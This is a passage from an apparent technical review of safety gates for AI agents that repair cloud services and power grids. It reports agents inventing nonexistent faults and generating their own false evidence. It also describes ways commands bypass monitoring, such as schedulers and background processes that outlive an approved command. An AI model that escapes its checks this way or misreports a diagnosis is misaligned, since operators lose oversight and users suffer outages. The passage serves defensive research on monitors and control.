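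Enforcement still protects against an agent that doesn't check. A script that never called the gate caused 72 violations when it could act without approval and none when approval was compulsory, although it then got nothing done. Both language models come from one developer, and a new version can behave quite differently, as GPT-5.3 did in RAIL Guard. An operator who can't be sure how careful the next model will be has good reason to make the check compulsory.

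### Counting sources instead of opinions

Several agents that agree may also be relying on a single reading. He and Yu give the example of a database with one primary copy, which accepts changes, and two replicas. If the primary stops answering because it has crashed, the right repair is to promote a replica. If it is healthy but cut off from the network, promoting a replica leaves two primaries accepting different changes, and the data diverge. Five agents that all read the same failed health check can't tell these cases apart by discussing it.

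He and Yu's gate therefore counts the physical sources behind a proposal, not the number of agents that agree. In the example, it requires three sources: an ordinary query to the database, a separate management connection to the machine, and the record of which copy currently holds the role of primary. It also keeps a list of every fault that could explain the readings, and allows a change only if it would be safe under every fault not yet ruled out. Until then, the agent may only gather more evidence.

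On 31 test incidents, with simple programs standing in for agents, this gate let through no unsafe changes. A single agent without the gate made six, as did a majority vote of five agents. An earlier version of the gate had let one through because the system changed while the gate was collecting evidence, so the result of zero comes partly from a retest. The revised gate also let through no unsafe changes on 12 new incidents. One agent with access to all the sources did as well as five.

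Five other incidents violated the gate's assumptions. For example, the list of possible faults might omit the real one, or two sensors listed as separate might fail together. The gate approved the unsafe change in all five. When language models made the proposals over repeated runs, 47 of 75 such attempts went through, and the models' own cautious behavior stopped the other 28. In these runs, the agents' judgment partly made up for the gate's missing information, which is an argument for having both. He and Yu wrote and labelled all the incidents themselves.

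A mixture of different checks fails less often than several similar ones. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, compared checks on 560 commands that should have been blocked. Two model reviewers each missed 10.5% of the commands. If their errors were unrelated, both would have missed the same command 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. A set of written rules and one reviewer both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from unrelated errors. However, every check in this study read only the text of the command. If opening a line is dangerous only because of the load at that moment, the text doesn't include that information, so the rules and the reviewer will probably both miss the danger.

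Bilal and colleagues recommend that systems record where each reading came from, compare readings from different sources, and take no action when the evidence is too weak. To follow this advice, operators need to know which sources share a cable, a supplier or a database. The phase records show how easily a shared dependency can go unnoticed.

### Commands that never reach the gate

Even with good evidence, a check is no use if the command bypasses it. Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect, and worked out which ones a check can cover from different positions. The table shows four of the eight arrangements they analysed and counts only the paths that a check in that position always covers. The kernel is the core of the operating system, which handles every program's access to files and networks.

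| Position of the check | Paths covered, out of 15 | What the check can read |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway in front of remote tools | 1 | The full request |
| Gateway that also carries calls to local tools | 3 | The full request |
| The agent software's own permission system | 5 | Tool, parameters and the session so far |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | File names, network addresses and processes |

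Five paths bypass checks at every position above the kernel. An agent can, for example, hand a job to a scheduler that runs it later, or start a background process that keeps working after the approved command has finished. Adding a second gateway does not help. A check in the kernel can cover these paths, but it has little information about an action's purpose. It can record that a program opened a file without identifying the tool call that led to it. Most of the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified are in the positions with narrower coverage.

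Actual coverage can be lower still. Toyoda and colleagues ran 15 test actions under each arrangement and compared the check's log with an independent record from the kernel. ActPlane, which works in the kernel, missed eight of the 15, including all seven tool calls, because it monitors only some kinds of kernel activity. The test actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the figures in the table come mostly from analysis. Those figures also show only whether a check examined an action, not whether it made the right decision.

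An infrastructure operator can avoid much of this problem by placing the gate at the target, as Podala Narasimha does. The rule then applies whether the agent uses a tool, a script or a scheduled job. But the target has to apply the rule at every entry point, and Railway did not do this with its delay on deletions.

### A gate with a bug in it

A gate is also software, so it can be faulty. On October 4, 2021, Facebook's services disappeared from the internet for about six hours (Richard, 2022, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*). According to Facebook (2021), during routine maintenance, someone issued a command to assess the capacity of the backbone, the network that links its data centres. The command instead disconnected the whole backbone. Facebook had a tool that audited such commands to prevent this kind of mistake, but a bug kept the tool from stopping the command.

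An automatic safeguard then made things worse. Facebook had set its name servers, which tell other computers where to find its services, to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the data centres, because this normally indicates a faulty connection. This time every location lost contact at once, so all the servers withdrew even though they still worked. As with the silent database, the reading was correct but had two possible explanations, and the rule covered only one. During AWS's 2025 outage, automatic health checks similarly removed working equipment from service because network settings had not yet reached some new machines. Engineers eventually turned off the automatic removal.

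Facebook's engineers could not get in through the normal network or the separate emergency one, and many of their diagnostic tools depended on the name servers. They had to go to the data centres in person, where physical security slowed them down. Escalating refused or failed commands to a person works only if that person can still reach the system, so the emergency route must not depend on anything the agent can switch off.

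Facebook has not disclosed the command or the bug, and Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, got no further details when it asked about the audit tool, so it is impossible to say whether ordinary testing would have found the fault. Before each experimental run, Toyoda and colleagues send the gate an action that it must refuse, and they start only when the refusal appears in its log. Operators could do the same regularly with several kinds of forbidden command, which would at least reveal a gate that has stopped working altogether. A bug that affects only one unusual command could still go unnoticed until someone issues it.

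## Which errors and biases a command check cannot catch

A command check tests whether a command breaks a rule or a limit. Even with accurate data and no bugs, it can approve a command that fixes nothing, because a command based on a wrong diagnosis may break neither. It can also approve a series of commands that together treat some people much worse than others, because each command is acceptable on its own.

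### Harmless repairs that fix nothing

In one SREGym problem, the front end of an online shop lacks a setting that it needs to send requests. Clark and colleagues report that neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the front end. Claude Code blamed the software that collects request traces. Stratus noticed that a different program had a low memory limit, mistook this for the fault and raised the limit.

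Most gates would allow that command. The program exists, the low limit is real, the new value can stay within a cap, and anyone can reverse the change. A digital twin would predict no damage. Stratus's undo rule would also keep the change, because the severity score would not rise.

An agent can cause harm by losing time on repairs that don't help. Suppose a disk is 70% full and filling by two percentage points a minute. If the agent tries five harmless but ineffective repairs at three minutes each, every one can pass the command check, and the disk will be full at the end. A rule can limit this loss without identifying the right repair, for example by passing the incident to a person after two repairs that didn't help. Yu and colleagues propose a similar safeguard, a supervisor that tracks the state of the task and can force the agent to stop. They have tested it only by replaying recorded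 failures, and its test for repeated calls would miss five different useless repairs.

Agents also try to repair things that don't exist. In another SREGym problem, a bad setting made programs clear out unused memory far too often. One agent saw a gap of about 300 milliseconds between two services in the request traces and concluded that a network rule was delaying traffic by 150 milliseconds in each direction. There was no such rule. A gate can easily refuse a command to delete a missing rule, but the refusal doesn't help the agent find the bad memory setting.

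Models seem especially prone to this when they have little information. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) asked models to predict causes from written incident reports and found that they made up plausible ones. When file uploads failed because of a configuration change in a load balancer, a model attributed the failures to an unspecified "backend service, API, or database". Automatic scoring still rated the answer highly because it shared many words with the correct one.

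An agent can produce its own false evidence. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes agents that test a connection on the wrong port, see it fail, and treat the failure as a symptom of the incident. The failed connection is in the log, so a gate that compares the agent's stated reason with telemetry would accept that reason.

### When several faults coincide

Partial explanations cause similar trouble. No agent found both causes of SREGym's self-sustaining overloads. One cause, the trigger, is visible in request traces, but the other, a tight limit on computing resources, produces no errors and appears only in the configuration. Codex found the limit in one run, but blamed the whole failure on it and dismissed the trigger. Either cause alone supports a sensible command that a gate should allow. Correcting only the trigger doesn't end the overload, although some agents restored service by also restarting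 the affected programs.

In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on overlapping faults. They injected about sixty faults into a running application over an hour, with about six active at a time on average, and called the agent every two minutes. A policy layer checked the target of every change and limited how many changes the agent could make. For each fault, an agent earned a third of the credit for linking it to its alerts, a third for locating it and a third for repairing it, in that order. Attempting a forbidden operation halved the score for the whole run.

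The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. Agents often located faults but almost never repaired them before the faults ended. The test is deliberately harsher than a normal hour in production, and each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes, so some of the failures happened because agents were too slow. Still, a policy layer that blocks forbidden changes evidently does little to make permitted changes work.

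Tian and colleagues also define a measure of intervention risk, the share of an agent's actions that are forbidden or affect services outside the incident. A useless restart inside the affected area adds nothing to this measure. Their measure of service degradation does reflect it:

$$D = \int \min\{1,\ e(t) + \ell(t)\}\, q(t)\, dt, \qquad \text{degradation level} = \frac{D_{\text{agent}}}{D_{\text{no action}}}$$

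Here *e* is the share of requests that fail, ℓ is the share that take longer than 2.5 seconds, and *q* is the number of requests per second. The denominator comes from a run with the same faults and no agent. A level above 100% means users would have been better off if the agent had done nothing. An operator can't make this comparison during a real outage, but can make it in a test before giving the agent permission to change anything.

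### Anchoring, order and a preference for acting

Anchoring means settling on one explanation too early and neglecting the alternatives. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) studied it in an infrastructure task, diagnosing faults in cloud software. They gave six open models alerts from two systems, with one fault at a time, and ran 48,000 diagnoses. They then used GPT-5 to check 3,073 of the records for 16 kinds of reasoning failure. Diagnoses that showed anchoring were at least 15 percentage points less likely to be correct than those that didn't. The same was true when a model chose its evidence arbitrarily, repeated steps without making progress, or stuck to a claim after seeing contrary evidence.

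These are correlations, and a fault that is hard to diagnose might cause both the anchoring and the wrong answer. The models were also weak. The best one had the right location and type of fault among its top three answers in 36% of cases on the easier system and 9% on the harder one. But the stronger agents in SREGym also settled on the first plausible anomaly, so greater capability had not removed the problem by early 2026.

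The evidence on order effects comes from outside infrastructure. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested models on repeated choices between options with uncertain payoffs. The models developed lasting preferences from small accidental differences between the options, and new evidence barely changed those preferences. The order of the prompt also influenced their answers. If an agent on a power network always reads the districts in alphabetical order, it might keep choosing the first one for reasons unrelated to the grid.

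Several studies found that models tend to act rather than wait, but none of them involved infrastructure either. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), GPT-4o advised on which students needed help. At one point in the course 70.1% of them needed none, yet the model recommended intervening for 73.5%. *To Call or Not to Call* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that six models were much better at identifying when to use a tool than when not to. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) found that models playing a group game changed their answers far more than people did, even when keeping the same answer could have helped the group.

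This bias can also lead models to ask too many questions. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) found that models asked for clarification, or proposed changing the request, when they already had an acceptable action. In a control room, this would interrupt operators more often, and they already tend to approve requests too readily.

SREGym offers some indirect evidence about infrastructure. Agents sometimes tried to repair its noise, which they should have left alone. But every SREGym problem also contains a real fault, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent would meddle with a healthy system. Operators could measure this fairly easily by sending an agent false alarms in a test environment.

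None of these studies tested whether agents divide power, water or network capacity unfairly between groups of people. The concern that they might is inferred from biases in other tasks, and the size of any such bias on real infrastructure is unknown.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Even a better-engineered gate can't catch every bias, because some rules can't be enforced by watching commands. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it only watches the steps of one run and stops the run before a violation. Each run must keep or break the rule on its own. A violation must become apparent after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can make up for it.

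Rules like this are called safety properties, a technical term that covers much more than physical danger. If Γ is the set of acceptable runs and σ is a run, then Γ is a safety property when

$$\sigma \notin \Gamma \ \Rightarrow\ \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin \Gamma$$

Here σ[..i] is the first *i* steps of the run, and τ is any possible continuation. The formula means that every unacceptable run reaches a point after which no continuation can make it acceptable. A limit on the flow through a power line is a safety property, since the violation happens when the flow exceeds it.

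"No district stays without power forever" is not a safety property, because an outage of any length might still end. Schneider discusses the same problem with access to computers, where a maximum waiting time solves it. Similarly, "no outage lasts more than two hours" is a safety property, because it is violated at a definite moment. But a monitor that can only stop things can't enforce every safety property. A gate that can only refuse commands can't enforce the two-hour limit, because it can't switch the power back on.

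*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes rules that apply to the set of all runs a system could produce. For example, a company might promise that the average response time over all runs will be below one second. A slow run may then be acceptable, depending on how fast the others are, though it would break the promise if each run had to meet the limit. Another example is noninterference, which requires that the commands of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users observe. Judging one run means comparing it with another in which those commands are missing.

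A command check cannot enforce a rule that an agent's choices must not depend on who lives in a district. The rule concerns what the agent would have done if other people had lived there, and the record of one run doesn't contain that information.

Refusing commands can even create a bias. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs don't depend on the secret, but removing all the runs except those that output the secret leaves a program that always reveals it. A gate also removes runs. Suppose an agent chooses at random which of four districts to disconnect, and the gate refuses the two that contain hospitals. All the outages then fall on the other two. This bias may well be justified, but the operator would not find its cause by studying the agent.

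### Seven evenings out of ten

Suppose a grid is short of power on ten evenings, and each evening an agent disconnects one of four districts for an hour. It chooses district A seven times. Every command respects the line ratings, the maximum outage length and the list of protected customers, so a gate that checks each command separately approves them all.

A quota can prevent this. Like the rule on repeated restarts, it requires the gate to keep a record of earlier commands. Let *N* be the number of times the agent has disconnected district *d* by evening *t*. The rule is

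$$N_d(t) \le 3 \quad \text{for every district } d \text{ and every } t \le 10$$

| Evening | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's choice | A | A | B | A | A | C | A | A | D | A |
| Gate's decision | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |

The quota is a safety property, because a fourth outage in district A breaks it immediately and no later choice can undo that. On the four evenings when the gate blocks an outage in district A, the agent has to choose another district, and the other three can take these outages without exceeding the quota.

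The quota is a poor test of whether the agent is biased. If an agent chose districts at random with equal chances, some district would get seven or more of the ten outages only about 1.4% of the time, so district A's seven need an explanation. But some district would get at least four about 79% of the time, and the quota would block those choices too. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) makes the general point that a fair decision-maker can still produce a very uneven series in the short run.

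The agent might have chosen district A because it had the most load that could go off safely, because it came first in the list, or because a note described its residents as unlikely to complain. In each case the commands are identical. For the choice not to depend on the residents, the following must hold in every state of the grid:

$$P(d \mid x, r) = P(d \mid x, r')$$

Here *x* is the state of the grid, *r* and *r′* are two descriptions of the residents, and *P* is the probability that the agent chooses district *d*. The log contains only choices made under the actual description, *r*, so it provides no data for the right-hand side. A digital twin doesn't provide any either, because it simulates the grid and not the agent's decisions.

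### Better evidence for the diagnosis

A gate can guard against wrong diagnoses by requiring specific evidence before it allows a change. Bilal and colleagues include such evidence in an "assurance contract", which sets out the tools, checks and duties for each level of autonomy. For example, a gate might let an agent raise a program's memory limit only if the program has run out of memory since the incident began. If the program in the online shop had not done so, the gate would have refused Stratus's repair and given it a reason to look for another cause.

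The evidence also has to distinguish between the likely explanations. In a SREGym problem where a database had the wrong password, agents often blamed a low memory limit. They had already seen that the network connection to the database worked but the login failed, which suggests a rejected password rather than a lack of memory. One agent mentioned the password command several times but still blamed memory. Agents could have satisfied a gate that required only proof of a low memory limit.

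Riddell and colleagues recommend checks for sufficient evidence and for the right order of events, but did not test them. Cloud-OpsBench suggests that such checks would sometimes delay correct repairs. It describes agents that named the right component and cause without directly verifying the cause, which in one case was a mismatch between two labels. The delay from one more read-only query to verify the cause would usually be acceptable, except in an incident where seconds matter.

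A second diagnosis from different data could expose some anchoring. When Riddell and colleagues withheld metrics, models typically located the fault 7 to 15 percentage points less often, and when they withheld logs, models were up to 13 points worse at naming its type. Withholding request traces often improved the results, apparently because the traces were long and distracting. The agent that invented a network delay had fixed on a gap in the traces, so a second agent using only metrics and logs would at least not have started from that gap. Riddell and colleagues did not test whether comparing two such diagnoses catches errors, so the evidence for this check is indirect.

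Dependency graphs show which programs call one another and which machines they run on. A gate can use one to reject a diagnosis whose supposed cause has no path to the symptom. When Llama 3.3 explored such a graph with tools, the share of cases in which its top three answers included a valid path rose from 61% to between 73% and 78% on the easier system, but the share with the correct fault stayed at 29% to 31%. A valid path shows only that a fault could have spread that way, and several healthy programs may have valid paths to the same symptom.

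Bilal and colleagues argue that causal methods and dependency graphs should complement language models because they are easier to interpret and need less computing power. That seems sensible, provided operators use the graph to rule out explanations and don't treat a valid path as proof that an explanation is correct.

### Quotas, rotation and swapped labels

A simple quota can block the only safe command. Suppose the agent uses up district A's three outages on evenings when it could have safely disconnected any district, and on the eighth evening only A is safe to disconnect. The gate must then allow a command that breaks the quota, allow a line to exceed its rating, or pass the decision to a person.

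Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, describe a monitor that plans ahead to avoid this. It counts past decisions about two groups of people and overrides some new ones, so that the measured difference between the groups stays below a threshold. Each override has a cost, and the monitor minimises the expected total:

$$v(h) = \sum_x \theta(x)\, \min\{\,v(h, x, \text{keep}),\ c_x + v(h, x, \text{override})\,\}$$

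Here *h* is the history so far, θ(*x*) is the probability that the next case is *x*, and *c* is the cost of overriding the decision in that case. At the end of the period, *v* is zero if the difference is within the threshold and infinite otherwise, so the monitor avoids any path that ends above the threshold. On the grid, the monitor would probably move one of the early outages to another district and keep an outage in reserve for the evening when only A is safe.

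In tests on standard classifiers, every run over a fixed period ended within the threshold, usually with little loss of performance, though the loss grew as the threshold tightened. Those classifiers made yes-or-no decisions about people, so a version for four districts and a changing grid would need its own tests. Later work on energy shields makes the intervention gradual by overriding decisions at random, and more often as the outcomes become less even. But it might be hard to explain to residents that a random draw had moved the outage to their street.

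What the quota counts also matters. If it counts outages, district A could lose power for four hours at a time and the others for twenty minutes. Counting customer-hours would be fairer, but the worst outages could still fall on the same few streets within each district.

Rotation restricts the agent more than a quota does. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information leaks actually enforce a stricter rule that makes the leaks impossible. If the gate enforces a fixed order of districts A, B, C and D, the choice of district can't depend on who lives there. It also can't depend on the condition of the grid, so the gate would still need a way to make exceptions.

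To check whether the agent itself is biased, an operator can rerun its decisions with only the description of the district changed. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) explains that detecting this kind of violation generally takes several runs, and mentions a technique that runs the same system with different secret inputs. For the grid, the operator would save each evening's data, swap the descriptions of two districts, and ask the agent again without carrying out its answer. The earlier comparison of Claude's estimates when the user mentioned Anthropic or its rivals used a similar method. Neither that comparison nor any of the other tests of bias between groups involved infrastructure.

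An operator needs many reruns because a model's answers vary. If an agent chose district A 70% of the time under one description and 50% under another, the operator would need about 93 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 threshold. Nobody loses power during these reruns. However, only the description must change between the two sets of runs, and the agent may still recognise the district from its street names or power line numbers.

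Swapping labels also misses indirect bias. If poorer districts tend to have older lines and fewer hospitals, an agent that ignores who lives there may still disconnect those districts most often. The reruns would show no difference, but a quota would limit how many evenings residents spend without power.

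## What safety constraints cost in adaptability

A fixed rotation of power cuts prevents bias in the choice of district, but it must ignore the condition of the grid to do so. Many other safeguards also reduce adaptability. Any command a gate refuses might have repaired a fault for which nobody wrote a procedure. People who would rely on the model's judgment think strict limits greatly reduce an agent's ability to adapt to such faults. Others, who prefer advice, rules or simulation, think the loss is small, or worth accepting where a mistake can destroy equipment.

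The results for individual safeguards are mixed. Model reviewers left completion rates steady in RAIL Guard, and undo raised Stratus's success rate on one set of problems, but Xia's most careful gate refused 22% of safe requests near the voltage limit. These results are hard to compare because completion, success and refusal rates measure different things. An operator can measure how much a gate reduces adaptability in at least four ways.

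| Measure | How to obtain it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Success on unforeseen faults | Run the same agent with and without the gate on faults the rule writers have never seen | Harm done on the way to a repair |
| False rejections | Have experts or a simulator judge which refused commands were safe | Useful commands the agent had no way to propose |
| Delay | Time the recovery, including checks and waiting | Faults that nobody ever repairs |
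| Escalations | Count the decisions that go to a person | Whether the person decides well |

Success on unforeseen faults is the closest measure of adaptability. SREGym's 13 problems with failures that earlier benchmarks lacked would suit such a test. Counting how often the gate rejects safe actions is easier but can mislead. If an agent can choose from only four actions, the gate may never reject a safe one, yet the agent cannot fix a fault that requires a fifth.

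### The least restrictive safe controller

In the 1980s, control theorists worked out how little a safety mechanism has to forbid. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) describes a system as a sequence of events, such as a machine starting, finishing a job or breaking down. A supervisor watches these events and can prevent some, such as a start, but not others, such as a breakdown. It only forbids events and leaves the choice among the remaining options to somebody else.

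Let *L* be all the sequences that can physically happen and *K* the sequences the supervisor permits, including every beginning of a permitted sequence. Let Σᵤ be the events nobody can prevent. The supervisor can enforce *K* only if

$$K\,\Sigma_u \cap L \subseteq K$$

If an unpreventable event can follow a permitted sequence of events, the sequence that includes it must be permitted too. A rule that lets an agent open one of two power lines but forbids lightning from striking the other fails this test, so the supervisor would have to forbid the agent from opening the line.

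If two sets of safe sequences both pass the test, the set that combines them also passes. Every sequence in the combined set belongs to at least one of the original two, and an unpreventable event cannot take it out of that one. Combining all the safe sets that pass therefore gives a single largest one. Ramadge and Wonham call it "minimally restrictive" because no supervisor that meets the same requirements could permit more.

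They illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. The animals use separate one-way doors, and the supervisor can close all of them except one of the cat's. The two must never share a room, and both must always be able to return to where they started. In the least restrictive solution, either animal may leave its starting room first. If the cat leaves, the supervisor shuts the mouse in and lets the cat roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves, the supervisor shuts the cat in and lets the mouse visit only the rooms from which it can get back. Never opening a door would also keep both animals safe, but the theory shows how much of that restriction is unnecessary.

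*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to AI systems that learn by trial and error. Its "shield" is a program that either gives the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses or replaces an unsafe choice afterwards. The shield works from a written safety requirement and a simplified model of the surroundings. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that it blocks an action only if that action could make a violation unavoidable in some world consistent with the model.

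An agent can also give the shield a ranked list of actions, and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one. This should reduce adaptability less than a plain refusal, because the agent's second choice may repair the fault nearly as well. If every action on the list is unsafe, the shield substitutes an arbitrary safe action. That is reasonable for a learner in a simulation, but on a power network an arbitrary switching operation could interfere with the repair even if it broke no limit. It would usually be better to pass the case to a person.

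### Where the unnecessary refusals come from

According to this theory, a perfect gate would refuse only the commands it must refuse to meet the safety requirement, but real gates refuse more. Alshiekh and colleagues' example of a water tank shows why. The tank must stay below 100 litres. When its valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second, and users draw off 0 to 1 litres per second. To limit wear, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds each time it opens.

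In the worst case, 6 litres flow in during those three seconds and none flow out. Opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the tank to 99, which is acceptable, but opening it at 94 could bring it to 100. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. The other rows of the table show how different details would change this limit.

| Situation | Highest whole-litre level at which the valve may open |
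|---|---|
| As in the original example | 93 |
| Inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres a second, and the shield uses that figure | 95 |
| The gauge may be wrong by up to 2 litres | 91 |
| The valve closes one second late | 91 |
| The designers add a margin of 5 litres | 88 |

If the inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres a second but the model uses a maximum of 2, the shield blocks the valve from opening at 94 and 95 litres, although opening it would be safe at both levels. A better model, a better gauge or a faster valve would recover some of the lost range without making an overflow more likely. However, a wider margin may be the only protection against an unforeseen error.

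Missing rules have a different effect, which is to block commands the designers never considered. Suppose the tank also has a drain, and an agent proposes to open it before refilling the tank with fresh water. If the designers left the drain out of the model, a gate that denies by default will refuse the command even if it is safe. These refusals matter most for unforeseen faults, because an unusual repair is more likely to need a command that nobody considered.

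Gates often have to use simplified models because exact ones are too big. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) gives the example of ten machines with five states each, which together have nearly ten million states. A cloud service has far more parts. Designers group states together or model only part of the system, and where the simplified model doesn't distinguish a safe state from a dangerous one, the gate has to treat both as dangerous.

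Designers can also choose how much risk to accept. The shield in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is software that calculates the risk of each action in each state and blocks any whose risk exceeds a threshold. In one test, an agent crosses a slippery surface beside lava, and a threshold of 1% or 0.1% determines how far from the lava it must stay. In another, the agent must avoid an adversary. The paper argues that the shield helps the agent learn, because it can concentrate on its task instead of finding out by trial and error how to avoid capture. A language-model agent might benefit similarly from having a list of permitted commands from the start, because it wouldn't try commands that the gate would refuse.

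The theory takes the safety requirement as given, so even a "least restrictive" gate can reduce adaptability. If the requirement bans all irreversible effects, for example, the gate will block a command to cut off some customers during a power shortage, however good its simulator is.

### When no single gate is least restrictive

The argument for a single best supervisor assumes that the supervisor can observe every event. Suppose a substation has two lines, and at least one must stay in service. The gate can monitor line B's switch and lock line A's hand-operated switch, but it can't detect whether a crew has already opened line A's switch.

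The gate could lock line A's switch permanently and let the agent open line B, or it could leave line A to the crew and never let the agent open line B. Either rule is safe on its own, but combining their permissions is unsafe because the crew could open line A unseen and the agent could then open line B. Neither rule is less restrictive than the other, so somebody has to decide whether the crew's freedom or the agent's matters more.

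Wonham and colleagues report that this problem affects supervision under partial observation in general. There may be many rules that permit as much as possible while staying safe, and no obvious way to find a good one. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) restores a unique best answer by imposing a stricter condition, so the resulting supervisor may forbid more than necessary.

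More information can remove the choice. *Discussion on Supervisory Control by Solving Automata Equation* (2009) proves that when the supervisor can observe every event it can prevent, a largest solution exists if any solution does. A position sensor on line A's switch would meet that condition. A gate that receives every command before the command runs also meets it, at least for the commands. This gives operators another reason to stop commands from bypassing the gate, since one that does may force the gate to be stricter about all the others.

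Ramadge and Wonham note that a best solution may also fail to exist in versions of the theory that include communication delay. Goals that require something to happen "eventually" can cause the same problem. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015) gives the example of a system that earns a reward for every step it puts off reaching its goal. It can always gain by waiting one step longer, but waiting forever breaks the rule, so no plan is best. A deadline solves the problem, as it does for the rule that no outage may last forever.

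Gates that are each correct can also block each other. Wonham and colleagues warn that separate supervisors, each enforcing its own requirement without regard to the others, can bring a system to a standstill. For example, one team's gate might block a pump from starting until a valve is open, while another team's gate keeps the valve closed until the pump is running. Each rule could be sensible on its own, but together they prevent the agent from starting the pump or opening the valve, and testing each gate alone would not reveal the problem.

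### GuardedAct's threshold

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, measured the trade-off for a language model that repairs cloud services. In their system, GuardedAct, the model reads a diagnosis and proposes a ranked list of repairs from five types: restarting a service, draining traffic from it, shifting traffic elsewhere, limiting the rate of requests, and restoring an earlier configuration. A simplified copy of the system replays recent measurements and predicts each repair's effects over one minute.

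The predicted damage, or blast radius, of an action *a* is

$$B(a) = \sum_{s} w(s)\, p(s \mid a)$$

The sum covers the services within three dependency steps of the target. The weight *w* is a service's share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and *p* is the fraction of the simulated minute during which the action degrades that service. The gate then calculates a rollback-confidence score:

$$RC(a) = 1 - \frac{B(a)}{B_{\max}}\,\bigl(1 - r(a)\bigr)$$

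*B*<sub>max</sub> is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed in the same incident, and *r* is a fixed estimate, between 0 and 1, of how easily operators can reverse that type of action. The action runs automatically if the score is at least 0.6 and otherwise goes to a person.

| Action | Reversibility *r* | Score at half the maximum blast radius | Score at the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
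| Restart | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Drain traffic | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Shift traffic | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Limit request rate | 0.45 | 0.725 | 0.45 |
| Restore configuration | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

At half the maximum blast radius, a restart scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 and goes to a person, while restoring a configuration scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95 and runs at once. This is sensible because an operator can tolerate more predicted damage from an action that is easy to reverse.

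The scoring also has two weaknesses. Restoring a configuration never scores below 0.90, so at the default threshold the gate approves it however much damage the simulation predicts. And because each score depends on the worst repair in the list, the same restart can pass or fail depending on which other repairs the model proposed. A restart with a blast radius of 0.2 scores 0.10 if it is the worst repair in the list. If the model adds a repair with a blast radius of 2, the restart's score rises to 0.91 and the gate approves it. Scoring against a fixed maximum blast radius would avoid this second problem.

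Cai and colleagues tested four approaches on a social-network application with 30 running components. They injected five faults, such as a memory leak and an invalid configuration, and ran each approach 100 times per fault. Recovery means the system was healthy again within five minutes. Collateral damage is the percentage of previously unaffected services that the repair degraded.

| Approach | Recovery | Collateral damage | Mean recovery time | Actions sent to a person |
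|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 59.6 s | 0% |
| Fixed rules choose the repair | 66.0% | 19.8% | 60.0 s | 0% |
| Model limited to the five actions, no gate | 78.0% | 14.2% | 52.6 s | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 61.4 s | 35% |

Limiting the model to five types of action raised recovery by 14 percentage points and made it faster. GuardedAct raised recovery further. All five faults were of familiar kinds, though, and none needed an action outside the list. The results therefore show that constraints can improve routine repairs, but not whether they reduce the agent's ability to handle unforeseen faults.

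GuardedAct's average recovery time of about a minute is also hard to interpret, because it seems very short if people reviewed 35% of the actions. The reviewers may have answered almost instantly, or the average may leave out the cases they reviewed. Cai and colleagues do not explain how they counted review time, so operators should not assume that real escalations would add only a few seconds.

### What a stricter threshold buys

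Cai and colleagues then varied the threshold between 0.3 and 0.9.

| Threshold | Recovery | Harm | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94% | 12% | 5% |
| 0.55 | 90% | Below 4% | 28% |
| 0.7 | 82% | Below 4% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 65% | Below 2% | 80% |

Moving from the loosest setting to the strictest cuts harm by about 10 percentage points but cuts recovery by 29 and sends another 75% of actions to a person. Suppose these percentages all apply to the same number of incidents. Let *H* be the cost of one harmful repair, *F* the cost of one failed recovery and *R* the cost of one review. The strictest setting is worth choosing over the loosest if

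$$10H > 29F + 75R$$

If staff time costs nothing, safety constraints are worthwhile only if one harm is more than about 2.9 times as bad as one failed recovery. If a review costs a tenth as much as a failed recovery, the ratio rises to about 3.7. An online shop might consider the two about equally bad, since customers can't buy anything in either case. For an agent controlling a hospital's power supply, a harmful command could easily be a hundred times as bad as waiting for an engineer.

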